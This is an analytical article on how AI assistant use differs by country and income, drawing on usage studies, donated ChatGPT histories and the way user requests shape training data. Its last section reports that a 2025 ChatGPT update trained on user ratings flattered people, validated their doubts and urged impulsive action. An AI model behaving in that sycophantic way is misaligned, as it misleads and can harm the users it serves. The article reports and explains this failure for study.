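The choice of product matters more than the country. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI study reveals 70% of ChatGPT use is unrelated to work* (2025), coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT requests worldwide, while practical guidance, writing and information seeking together made up nearly 78%. On Claude, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36%. The categories aren't identical, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of more than eightfold. By comparison, India's coding share on Claude is less than one and a half times the global average. A company that trained only on Claude's requests would therefore get a heavily technical mix even if it weighted every country equally.

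Appel and colleagues also grouped requests by similarity and looked for kinds that were unusually common in particular countries:

| Country | Unusually common requests | Compared with the global share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cooking and meal planning | 1.43 times |
| United States | Job applications and CVs | 1.41 times |
| Brazil | Translation and language learning | 6.4 times |
| Brazil | Legal help and drafting | 5.0 times |
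| Vietnam | Mobile app development | 1.85 times |
| India | Fixing the layout of web and mobile apps | 2.4 times |

The American list also included relationship advice, travel planning and medical questions, which fits the finding that richer countries have more personal use. But every ratio above 1 understates how much a country differs from the rest of the world, because the global average includes that country's own conversations. The American share of cooking requests would be about 1.6 times the share in the rest of the world, and the Brazilian share of translation requests about eight times.

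A more serious problem is that the method could miss requests specific to countries with little use. It considered only requests that made up at least 1% of conversations both in the country and worldwide. Nigeria supplied about 0.7% of all conversations, so a kind of request that only Nigerians made could not have reached the worldwide threshold, even if they had asked for nothing else. Anthropic's privacy rules also removed any group of requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. The comparison can show which globally common requests are especially popular in a country, but it misses needs that are important there and rare elsewhere. A model trained mainly on other countries' use may have had the least training on requests of this kind.

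### Delegating a task or working through it

Countries also differ in how people use an assistant for the same kind of task. Anthropic distinguishes automation from augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task and gives little input beyond feedback, as when a student tells Claude to write an essay. In augmentation, the user learns from Claude, develops the work with it or asks it to check something, as when a student asks why a paragraph is unconvincing.

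Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with a low AUI were more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after accounting for differences in the mix of tasks between countries. For each country, they multiplied each task's share of use by its worldwide automation rate and added the results to get the automation share expected from the country's tasks alone. They then compared the remaining differences in automation with the remaining differences in AUI. Each extra point of AUI was associated with about three percentage points less automation, and the relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation.

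Anthropic found the same tendency in November 2025, although the worldwide automation share had fallen from 49% to 45% since August. People in low-use countries also brought longer tasks and left more of the decisions to Claude. By Claude's estimate, Indian users' tasks would have taken a person 3.8 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours globally. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making users left to Claude, India scored 3.60, modestly above the global score of 3.38.

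For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic asked about 9,700 regular Claude users how much of their work AI could already do on its own. Answers from high-income countries were about ten percentage points lower on average than those from other countries. The gap may reflect different jobs or expectations, and regular Claude users are an unusual group in any country, but the result is consistent with the conversation data on delegation.

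All of this evidence about delegation comes from use of Claude. OpenAI has a roughly similar measure for ChatGPT, which separates requests for information from requests for a task or finished product. Requests for a task or finished product made up about 45% of work-related conversations in India in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Expanding our presence in Brazil* reports 53% of work-related messages in Brazil. Two countries are too few to show a relationship with income. Worldwide, people are more than twice as likely to ask for a finished product at work as outside it, so comparing ChatGPT use across countries would also require accounting for how much of each country's use is for work.

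### Images in Latin America

Some regional differences don't follow income. In its August 2026 release, OpenAI reported that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages in the second quarter involved multimedia, which it described as the fastest-growing use. In Brazil and Colombia, the share was more than 10%. According to OpenAI's documentation, the category covers creating and analysing images and producing or finding other media. The company presents high multimedia use as a Latin American pattern and doesn't link it to national income.

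People in Brazil still use AI assistants mainly for text. OpenAI's *Desbloqueando oportunidades economicas para o Brasil* lists help with writing and learning as the most frequent uses, at 20% and 15% of messages. But image use had grown since OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026. The 2024 Copilot data and the 2025 Claude data predate that growth, so a developer who relied on them to decide which requests matter in Latin America would miss one of the region's most distinctive uses.

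## What do people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan use ChatGPT for?

In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 1,252 paid volunteers donated their ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. These histories show what people ask in more detail than company statistics, which give only broad categories of use. Most of the 202,590 conversations, which run from December 2022 to February 2026, have nothing to do with a job or a course. People asked about their health, translated between Urdu and English, looked for ways to earn money and talked through personal problems.

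### Personal use, coursework and work

A language model labelled each conversation as work, coursework or personal, with "personal" covering everything that was neither of the other two.

| Country | Donors | Median age | Men | Personal | Coursework | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 25 | 77% | 62% | 20% | 18% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 30 | 53% | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Brazil | 246 | 32 | 45% | 64% | 14% | 23% |
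| Pakistan | 206 | 24 | 76% | 55% | 24% | 21% |

Personal use was the largest category in every age group in every country. It fell below half only among donors aged 18 to 25 in Nigeria (45%) and Pakistan (49%), who had more coursework.

The donors' ages explain some of the differences between countries. Brazil's coursework share, for example, is low partly because its donors are older. Among donors aged 18 to 25, coursework made up 24% of conversations in both Brazil and India, 34% in Pakistan and 36% in Nigeria. If the study's three age groups counted equally, the shares would be about 16% in India and Brazil, 20% in Pakistan and 23% in Nigeria. This partly fits the finding from Copilot and Claude that poorer countries use AI more for schoolwork, since Brazil is the richest of the four. But India is much poorer than Brazil and has about the same share. The groups are also small, with only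 45 Brazilians and 56 Nigerians aged 18 to 25.

Coursework made up 26% of Indian women's ChatGPT conversations and 18% of Indian men's. This was the only gender gap in purpose that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap in Pakistan looks larger, at 33% for women and 21% for men, but only 50 of the donors there were women, so the data are compatible with anything from a 26-point gap to a small one in the opposite direction.

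### Why is the work share in India so low?

Work made up 18.5% of the Indian donors' conversations, while OpenAI puts it at about 35% of Indian messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare their figure with an older global figure of 27% and attribute the difference to their donors being young and including many students. Age cannot explain the gap with OpenAI's Indian figure, because OpenAI's Indian users are about as young. People aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of India's messages, and 85% of the donors were 35 or younger. Even among donors aged 36 and over, work made up only 24% of conversations, so reweighting the donors by age could not raise the total to 35%.

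Gender doesn't explain the gap either. The Indian donors were more male than OpenAI's Indian users, but men had the higher work share, so correcting the balance would widen the gap slightly. The dates of the conversations don't explain it. Work was the main use in OpenAI's Indian data until early 2025, so the donors' older conversations should have raised their work share, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported in their draft that it stayed at roughly 15% to 25% throughout.

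Some of the gap may come from how the two studies count. OpenAI counts messages, which gives long conversations more weight. If work conversations had 2.4 times as many messages as the others, the 18.5% of conversations that are for work would make up 35% of messages, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't report conversation length by purpose. OpenAI also has no separate category for coursework, so its classifier may label some of it as work. To close the gap, it would have to label about four fifths of coursework that way, which seems unlikely.

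The main reason is probably the donors' occupations. The researchers recruited them on Clickworker and offered payment based on the local minimum wage. A software engineer in Bangalore who uses ChatGPT all day at work has little reason to sell a chat history for that amount. OpenAI samples from all individual accounts, so its 35% is the better estimate of how much Indian use is for work. The donated histories are more useful for learning what people ask about.

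### What the broad categories contain

Under OpenAI's categories, the four countries look much like each other and like the rest of the world. Practical guidance made up between 27.5% and 29.5% of conversations in each. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports 28.1% for ChatGPT worldwide. The countries look much less alike in the results of clustering:

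| Country | Largest cluster | Second largest | Also prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Health and wellness, 8.0% | Programming, 7.7% | Online earning, 5–6% |
| Nigeria | Creative writing, 10.4% | Current affairs, 7.0% | Religion, literature and philosophy, 5.5% |
| Brazil | Health and wellness, 9.2% | Social media and marketing, 8.3% | Self-reflection and emotions, about 5.5% |
| Pakistan | Urdu–English translation, 7.2% | Mathematics, 6.6% | Online earning, 5–6%; religious questions, 3.0% |

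When the researchers merged the clusters into broader themes, health accounted for 10.1% of Indian and 17.3% of Brazilian conversations. They suggest that people ask ChatGPT about symptoms because doctors are scarce or expensive. That may be true, but a high share of health questions is weak evidence of poor access to doctors, because health is a common subject in the United States too. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations, it was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten. The donated histories also don't show whether the answers were accurate or what people did with them.

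Translation is more specific to one country. Pakistan again led the four countries in OpenAI's translation category, with 6.3% of conversations, compared with 2.8% in Brazil and 0.9% in Nigeria. The clusters also identify the pair of languages, which a developer would need to know to test the right translations.

Clustering can hide some uses of ChatGPT. Religion accounted for 5.3% of conversations in Nigeria, 2.8% in Pakistan and 0.0% in India and Brazil. The zeros mean that no Indian or Brazilian cluster had a name that matched the theme, so any religious conversations there were counted in other clusters. One of the researchers' examples is a Brazilian who pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation. Similarly, self-reflection was among the five largest clusters only in Brazil, but India had a smaller cluster about emotional struggles and self-worth.

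Many of the conversations the model labelled as work were about finding jobs or earning money. In India, CVs, job searches, online earning and making money with AI together made up 41% of work conversations. The largest work cluster in Pakistan was online earning, at 13.8%, and the largest in Nigeria was career development and job search, at 19.2%. Recruitment on Clickworker can't fully explain the interest in online earning, because the Nigerian donors came from the same site and online earning was not among their 15 largest clusters. However, some of their questions about it may have been grouped under other names, such as "online platforms".

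Coursework topics also varied by country. The largest clusters were mathematics and programming in Pakistan, academic writing in Nigeria, and general knowledge and translation between Portuguese and English in Brazil. In India, 3.8% of coursework conversations were about eligibility for "SSC" exams, probably the recruitment tests for government jobs. A fixed global list of topics is unlikely to have a category for SSC eligibility.

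These differences are between groups of donors, and the groups differed in more than nationality. Some of the gender differences are real, since OpenAI also finds that, judging by first names, Pakistan's ChatGPT users are among the most male and Brazil's among the most female. Other differences may come from how the donors were recruited. A fifth of the Indian donors paid for ChatGPT Plus, compared with one of the 243 Nigerians and three of the 206 Pakistanis, so comparing India with Nigeria partly means comparing subscribers with people on the free version. The study can show that religious questions or job applications are a substantial use for some people in a country, but not what share of national use either makes up. A difference of a few percentage points between two countries may have nothing to do with nationality.

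### Personal details and requests together

The researchers also sorted conversations by the user's purpose. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means having ChatGPT carry out a task, and "expressing" means sharing emotions, statements or reflections. By the end of the period, expressing made up about a fifth of conversations in each country, up from a few percent three years earlier.

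Such a rise could simply mean that more expressive people had joined. To check, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 donors who each had at least 30 conversations spread over at least a year. The median gap between the two periods was 20 months. On average, the expressive share of a person's conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of people. The increase was 16.2 points in Brazil, 15.7 in India, 10.5 in Nigeria and 9.6 in Pakistan, while the share of asking fell by 10.6 points overall. The unusual sample affects this result least, because it compares people with themselves, though it still covers only fairly active users.

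The labels are a bigger problem than the sample. In the hand check, only 35% of the conversations labelled expressive belonged in that category, although the model found 78% of those that did. If these rates hold generally, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about

$$20\% \times \frac{0.35}{0.78} \approx 9\%$$

The other 13% of conversations would be requests mislabelled as expressive. In early 2023 the model labelled only a few percent of all conversations expressive, so the number of mislabelled requests must have grown too. Much of the measured rise therefore probably comes from people adding personal details to ordinary requests.

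The conversations themselves support this. One researcher read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all contained a request. An Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. A Nigerian user had paid an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. Because only one person read the conversations, we can't tell from them how common each type is, but they do show users supplying context that the assistant would otherwise lack. An assistant would serve these users poorly if it responded only to their feelings or only to their question.

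OpenAI uses "expressing" differently, only for messages in which the user wants neither information nor action. Most of the conversations the researcher read would not fit that definition, so it is risky to compare the donors' figure of a fifth with the 11% of messages worldwide in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

Expression may have grown because users learned that details bring better answers, or because newer models encouraged them to say more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they can't separate the two explanations, but one of their results favours the second. People who started in 2022 or 2023 and people who started in 2024 had nearly the same expressive share in any given quarter, with an average gap of 2.7 points. If each user had learned gradually, the newer group should have lagged well behind, so a change that affected everyone at once, such as a new model, fits better.

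### Which language people use

People were less likely to use their country's main ChatGPT language when expressing themselves than when asking for a task:

| Country | Main language in the data | Task requests in that language | Expressive conversations in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | English | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Nigeria | English | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Pakistan | English | 86.7% | 73.9% |
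| Brazil | Portuguese | 85.2% | 76.3% |

Outside Brazil, expressive conversations are in English less often than task requests mostly because of their subjects, rather than because people switch to their mother tongue when a conversation becomes personal. Task requests are often about code or CVs, which people tend to handle in English, while expressive conversations are more often about subjects that people discuss in other languages anyway. Indian health conversations, for example, were 68.2% English when expressive and 68.9% English otherwise. Within the 15 clusters in each country that had the most expressive conversations, the median gap was only 0.8 points. In Brazil, a switch to the mother tongue can't be the reason for the gap, since Portuguese is already most people's mother tongue.

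The exceptions include conversations in India about emotional struggles and self-worth, which were 70.8% English when expressive and 80.7% otherwise. For greetings and small talk in Nigeria, the figures were 50.6% and 90.2%, though software that detects languages is less reliable on short texts. It is also unreliable on Hindi and Urdu written in the Latin alphabet, so the researchers recorded only whether a conversation was in the main language. Still, nearly a third of the expressive conversations about emotional struggles and self-worth in India were not in English, and a developer who tested such requests only in English would miss them.

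### Did people start delegating more?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported growth in delegation in their draft, but not in the September 2026 version. In the later version, the share of conversations in which people hand over a task stayed roughly flat everywhere except Nigeria, and it fell by 3 points when the same users were compared over time. The researchers don't discuss the reversal, but changes in their labelling could explain it.

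The draft labelled each conversation as a whole, while the later version used the most common label among the user's messages. Suppose someone asks for a CV, then sends three messages describing their jobs, education and skills. The conversation as a whole is a request for a task, but three of its four messages are statements, which the new definition of expression includes. The conversation could therefore move from "doing" to "expressing" even though the user wanted a CV all along. If such exchanges became more common over time, relabelling would remove a rise in delegation and add to the rise in expression. This would also help explain why so many conversations labelled as expressive turned out to be requests. To test this, someone would have to relabel the conversations while changing one part of the method at a time.

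The draft also concluded more than its evidence supported. Its detailed results described the rise as most visible in India and Nigeria, and delegation in Pakistan as smaller and more volatile, but its discussion claimed a rise in all four countries. The researchers also cited a similar global trend, whereas OpenAI had described asking as the growing category in 2025, at 49% of messages against 40% for doing. The figures behind OpenAI's August 2026 release, *From asking to doing*, compare messages at work with messages outside work, so they don't show a change over time, despite the title.

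## Do recorded requests show what people need?

Conversation records show what people who use an assistant choose to ask it. They are weaker evidence of what a country's people need, because many people never use an assistant, and those who do may avoid requests they expect to fail. Schoolwork makes up a larger share of requests in poorer countries, and although this is the best-supported regional difference, it could arise even if people's needs were the same in richer and poorer countries.

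### Why might poorer countries ask for more schoolwork?

Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may be the first to take up AI wherever it arrives. If poorer countries are at an earlier stage of adoption, students would make up more of their users, and schoolwork's share of use would fall as other people joined. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its Claude data and adds that existing users may find new uses over time.

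Japan could help test whether the stage of AI adoption matters more than income in shaping what people use AI for. It is rich but ranked only 48th for AI use in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). If the stage of adoption matters more, schoolwork should make up a larger share of AI use in Japan than in most rich countries, after adjusting for Japan's older population.

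The evidence so far counts against a strong version of this explanation. Appel and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a country used Claude and its share of educational tasks. Many of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella were students, yet personal use made up more than half of conversations in all four countries. OpenAI reports that new users had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as in their first 28 days. Because that count is cumulative and can never fall, it is weak evidence that use broadens with time.

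Another possibility is that people use different products for different tasks. A Danish student might do homework with ChatGPT and ask Copilot for film recommendations, and the Copilot records would then make it look as if Danes mostly want entertainment. But schoolwork is more common in poorer countries on both Copilot and Claude, so people in rich countries would have to be taking their schoolwork to other products. That is possible, given how many people use ChatGPT, but it is less plausible than if the pattern appeared on only one product. Researchers could check by collecting the same people's histories from every assistant they use.

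Prices could also push some requests elsewhere, as Microsoft's researchers and Anthropic both suggest for paid work. To test this, a company could compare free and paying users in the same country, or compare requests before and after it introduces a cheaper plan. If cost had been keeping paid work off the product, the share of requests for paid work should rise after the cheaper plan is introduced. Anthropic's country comparison combines free and paid accounts, so it cannot separate what people want from what they can afford. Anthropic also suggests that people in richer countries have more free time and steadier internet access, which would make casual use easier.

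The remaining explanation is that needs differ. If so, the pattern should persist among people of the same age and occupation who use the same products on the same plans. Daepp and Slaughter did not make this comparison, and they call their study descriptive. They cite research in which people in poorer regions more often imagined using AI for learning and entrepreneurship, which fits a difference in need. But they also point out that in early internet studies, disadvantaged groups spent more of their time online on entertainment. Those studies often compared people within one country, so they don't directly contradict the AI results, but they make it harder to assume that people with fewer opportunities will always use a new technology mainly to learn.

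More than one of these explanations may be correct, and the records can't show how much each contributes. They also can't show whether fulfilling a request would meet the need behind it. A student who asks for a finished essay may need to learn how to write one, but a developer who counted such requests would learn only that people often ask for essays.

### Requests that nobody makes

In Anthropic's November 2025 data, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of conversations on the company's consumer service. Anthropic warns that if people avoid tasks they expect the model to fail at, such figures overstate what it can do. Avoidance also hides demand from the records. Suppose 60 nurses in northern Nigeria try an assistant in Hausa, a major language there, and 50 of them get poor answers and give up. Later records would include only the other ten, and a company might conclude that few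 nurses want help in Hausa.

The Copilot study's minimum of five conversations per user would have excluded most of those 50 nurses too. The minimum was sensible for studying regular users, but it removed people who had tried the product and found it useless.

Poor answers can also discourage people who write fluent English. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and in four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, the models answered about half of the British and American questions correctly but only 20% of the Nigerian ones. Accuracy on the Nigerian questions was another nine points lower in Yorùbá, the language with the worst results. Letting the models answer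 the Yorùbá questions in English raised accuracy by only about two points.

For these questions, missing knowledge was a bigger problem than language. But the test covers a narrow kind of fact, and 81 of the Nigerian answers came from a single survey report. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model scored 26% on statistics but 96% on culture and 98% on politics. A health official in Lagos who keeps getting wrong figures may stop asking for them, even if the assistant is good at everything else.

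### English on Copilot in 2024

Language gives some indication of which requests are missing. Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of Copilot users in each country who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The share of users was generally lower than the share of the population in Europe and the Americas, but higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania. People who took up AI early were more likely than their neighbours to have learned English at school, which probably explains some of that difference.

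The researchers then compared how often each language appeared with how well models handled it. They used the average scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, which has the same exam questions in many languages. Languages in which models scored below about 65% were rare, generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. The average score was 64.6% for 12 languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% for 12 languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% for five African languages, which hardly appeared in the conversations.

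The study sampled at most 250 users per country, so a language spoken in only one country could account for at most about 0.5% of the 54,841 users, apart from speakers living abroad. If half of all users wrote mainly in English, such a language would stay below a hundredth of English's use however well models handled it. For this reason, 65% should not be treated as the score at which people start using a language. The sampling limit doesn't apply to Spanish, French or Arabic, which are spoken in many countries. Arabic's rarity on Copilot is therefore better evidence that something was discouraging people from using it.

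The test scores are also imprecise. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of how translation errors and scoring details distort multilingual tests, initially found that GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English. Some models even appeared to lose more in French than in Swahili or Telugu, which have far less text online. Such a gap probably reflects problems with the test more than the models' ability in French.

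### What has changed since 2024

The Copilot data ends in September 2024, and models have improved greatly in many languages since. According to Microsoft, GPT-4o scored nine points lower in Japanese than in English on the MMLU exam questions. On a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions about the foundations of early reading in Swahili. The best scored nearly 98%, and models in the middle of the ranking scored about 80%.

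Progress has been uneven across languages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared chatbots on news from six regional services. The best reached 98% in Russian and 97.7% in Arabic, but every model did worst in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that the older Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili and Zulu as in English, but much worse in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo.

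Use has changed as well. OpenAI reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Copilot study's, because ChatGPT is a different product and OpenAI doesn't limit the number of users counted per country, which the Copilot study did. Still, the 2024 results are not good evidence that there is little demand for Arabic today. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of ChatGPT users since July 2023, but OpenAI considered only languages with at least a million users in June 2026, so this ranking leaves out most of the world's smaller languages.

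### Do poorly supported languages hold back adoption?

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared AI use in countries whose dominant language has little text online with use elsewhere. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The two groups of countries also differed in income, electricity, internet access and age structure. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated a remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8).

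They describe this as a shortfall of about 20%, because 2.1 points is about a fifth of the roughly 10% who use AI in those countries. It is also slightly less than a fifth of the unadjusted gap, so income, infrastructure and age appear to matter more than language. The estimate is uncertain, because two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero and, after weighting, the comparison group provided only as much information as about 21 countries.

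Assigning one dominant language to each country adds more uncertainty. Benin is classified as having a well-supported language and Ivory Coast is not, although French is the official language of both. Errors like this would usually make a real gap look smaller, and other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps. The study therefore supports a modest effect of language on adoption, but it can't show how use would change if models improved.

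Daepp and Slaughter suggest using model releases to find out. If a new model is much better in Korean but no better in Thai, for example, researchers could compare how use changed in South Korea and Thailand after its release. Microsoft points to a surge in South Korean use after GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean, but it doesn't make this comparison. Growth in use could plausibly have other causes. Microsoft mentions national policies in Japan, and its list of fast-growing countries includes El Salvador, where the share of people using AI rose 25.7% in under a year. Most people there speak Spanish, which models had long handled well.

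### People outside the records

The donated histories don't include people who mainly use AI through WhatsApp or a search engine. These people may ask for different things from those who open ChatGPT and write a long request. Misra and colleagues point out that low literacy can also keep people from using AI, even where the official language is well supported. Voice could help them, but only if the software recognises the language they speak.

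Others have no access at all. Microsoft puts internet access at 65.7% in the Global South and 90.1% in the Global North, so about a third of people in the South could not appear in any conversation log. Basic digital skills are less common, at 48.2% in the South and 70.1% in the North. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools built for specific tasks and adapted to local languages, along with investment in connectivity and skills. The people these tools are meant for have sent few requests to today's chatbots, so those requests are a poor guide to what the tools should do.

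### Does weak service lead to weaker service?

The worry is that missing requests perpetuate themselves:

1. An assistant serves a group of people badly, perhaps because it handles their language poorly or lacks local knowledge.
2. People in that group try it less often, give up sooner or ask only for what it does well.
3. The company then has few examples of what they wanted and little commercial reason to collect more.
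4. The next model learns mostly from other people's requests, and the service stays weak.

How much harm such a loop does depends on the strength of its links. Suppose a 1% fall in quality reduces requests by $a$%, and a 1% fall in requests reduces quality by $b$%. An initial 10% loss of quality then grows to roughly

$$\frac{10\%}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is below 1. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.4, the loss grows to 12.5% and stops there. It would keep growing only if $ab$ were 1 or more. The evidence on language and adoption suggests that $a$ is above zero but doesn't give its size, and it says nothing about $b$.

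Some evidence suggests that $b$ is small for basic language skills. African languages were almost absent from Copilot conversations in 2024, yet the best models now do very well on the Kiswahili test. Companies can improve a model's skill in a language using books, websites and paid translators, without waiting for its speakers to send requests. It is harder for them to learn from these sources what few people have written down about local life, or which tasks people would bring if the assistant could do them.

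ChatGPT's fast relative growth in poorer countries also counts against a runaway loop. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists Haiti, Tanzania and Myanmar among the countries that rose furthest in its ranking of messages per person. They started from low positions, and Tanzania moved from 102nd to 96th.

Microsoft's less encouraging estimates show a widening gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South, from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South used AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's latest report. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025.

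A loop could still affect particular kinds of request. For example, Tanzania could gain many new users who want help with English coursework while farmers who tried asking about a crop disease in Swahili gave up. National user numbers would rise, but the farmers' questions would still be missing from the data.

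## How do users' requests shape training and testing?

A company can train an assistant on users' requests, reward the kinds of answers that users rate well, or draw on what people ask when it writes rules and tests. The people who judge the answers are often not the ones who asked. Two papers from 2022 describe this process in unusual detail, although the companies behind them have both changed their methods since.

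### OpenAI's customers and contractors

OpenAI trained InstructGPT mainly on requests from its customers. Ouyang and colleagues took these from the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, where a notice told customers that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. To get started, the team had contractors make up requests, some based on uses that people had described when applying for access. The reinforcement learning step used about 31,000 requests, all from customers.

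For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge biased the group towards the company's own networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. Generating text, such as stories, accounted for 45.6% of requests. The researchers used at most 200 requests from each customer so that a few heavy users could not dominate, but this limit did not make up for the small number of customers in some countries.

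The contractors who judged the answers came from more varied places. Nineteen of the roughly 40 responded to a survey, and the reported percentages for nationality match 18 responses: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. But a contractor who did the job well was largely applying OpenAI's standards, so these nationalities are not good evidence that InstructGPT learned Filipino or Bangladeshi ideas of a good answer. OpenAI had chosen contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better. It then gave them written instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

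Those standards took some account of regional differences. The instructions for the final tests told contractors that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. But contractors could not see who had sent a request or why. If a customer in Manila asked what the president had announced, a contractor could mark down an answer that assumed the US president, but could not know that the customer meant the Philippine president.

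InstructGPT also provides some evidence that the choice of training requests matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained two comparison models on FLAN and T0, which are large collections of academic language tasks. These collections favour tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. On those customers' requests, the T0 model beat a model trained on contractors' example answers only 27% of the time, and the FLAN model only 30%. The mix of requests may not explain the whole gap, because the example answers also differed in style and the judges were contractors like those who had written them. The comparison also did not examine regional differences. But it shows that a large and varied training set can still be a poor match for what a particular group of users wants.

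### Workers who chose their own topics

For Anthropic's 2022 data, paid workers both wrote the requests and judged the answers. Bai and colleagues let them discuss any topic, ask for advice or set any text-based task. The judges knew what the requests meant because they had written them, which was an advantage over OpenAI's method. But the workers usually had no real need for the answers. A worker who made up a question about flights from Dallas to Atlanta, one of the examples in the instructions, would not discover an error by trying to make the trip. The researchers did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

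Anthropic's way of choosing workers also affected the topics they discussed. It picked workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It discouraged repetition, which the researchers thought might have pushed experienced workers towards esoteric subjects. Real users often make similar requests. For example, thousands of students may need help with the same chemistry topic. A dataset collected this way probably contains too few of these ordinary requests, whichever country the workers live in.

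The workers produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two answers, which gave another 44,000 comparisons. The examples of harm therefore depended on what a mostly American group thought to try. Anthropic published the helpfulness data for other developers to use, so these workers' choices could also influence models made elsewhere.

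### WildChat as training material

Developers who have no customers of their own can train on published conversations. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the developers of the open Tülu 3 models did this, and lists the sources of all 939,344 examples that the models first learned to imitate:

| Type of example | Share |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% |
| Coding | 15% |
| General requests, mostly from WildChat | 12% |
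| Safety and refusals | 12% |
| Recalling knowledge | 11% |
| Requests in many languages | 11% |
| Following precise instructions | 3% |

About half of the examples are mathematics or code, though coding made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT requests in OpenAI's 2025 figures. The developers collected examples of skills in which their earlier model lagged behind others, rather than trying to copy what people ask, and added or removed datasets to improve test scores. Many of the mathematics and coding problems were written not by users but by a model, which was given a short description of an imaginary person, such as a machine learning researcher.

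WildChat supplied 100,000 of the examples (11%) and nearly a quarter of the requests collected for the later preference stage. These are real requests, but WildChat's users tend to be technical and few live in poor countries.

The developers also trained a smaller version without WildChat. Its average test score fell from 60.1 to 58.9, a small drop but larger than the 0.3-point spread across five runs with different random settings. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, the score fell from 12.4 to 7.5, while mathematics scores hardly changed. Having fewer examples explains little of the fall in the chat score, because removing the much larger set of mathematics examples lowered it only to 12.0. Real requests therefore improved general chat in a way that the other material could not replace. The experiment doesn't show whether requests from Nigeria would improve answers for Nigerians in the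 same way.

Tülu 3's developers trained it to imitate GPT-4's replies in WildChat conversations. For the preference stage, they used artificially generated comparisons, without asking the original WildChat users which answers they liked. Tülu 3 may therefore reflect much of OpenAI's idea of a good answer, including any assumptions about where users live.

The multilingual examples came mostly from Aya, a public collection of requests in many languages. But multilingual skill is not among the seven core skills the developers set out to improve and test. If the Aya examples were too few or of the wrong kind, the developers would not have seen it in the main scores.

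### Ratings from users

Ratings let users judge the answers to their own requests, which OpenAI's contractors and those who later reused WildChat could not do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training on these ratings contributed to a flawed update of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, released on 25 April 2025. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

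OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weights affect what the model learns. With just two signals, a simplified version of the total reward would be

$$R = w_m r_m + w_u r_u$$

where $r_m$ is the score from the main signal, $r_u$ is the score from user ratings, and the $w$s are their weights. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

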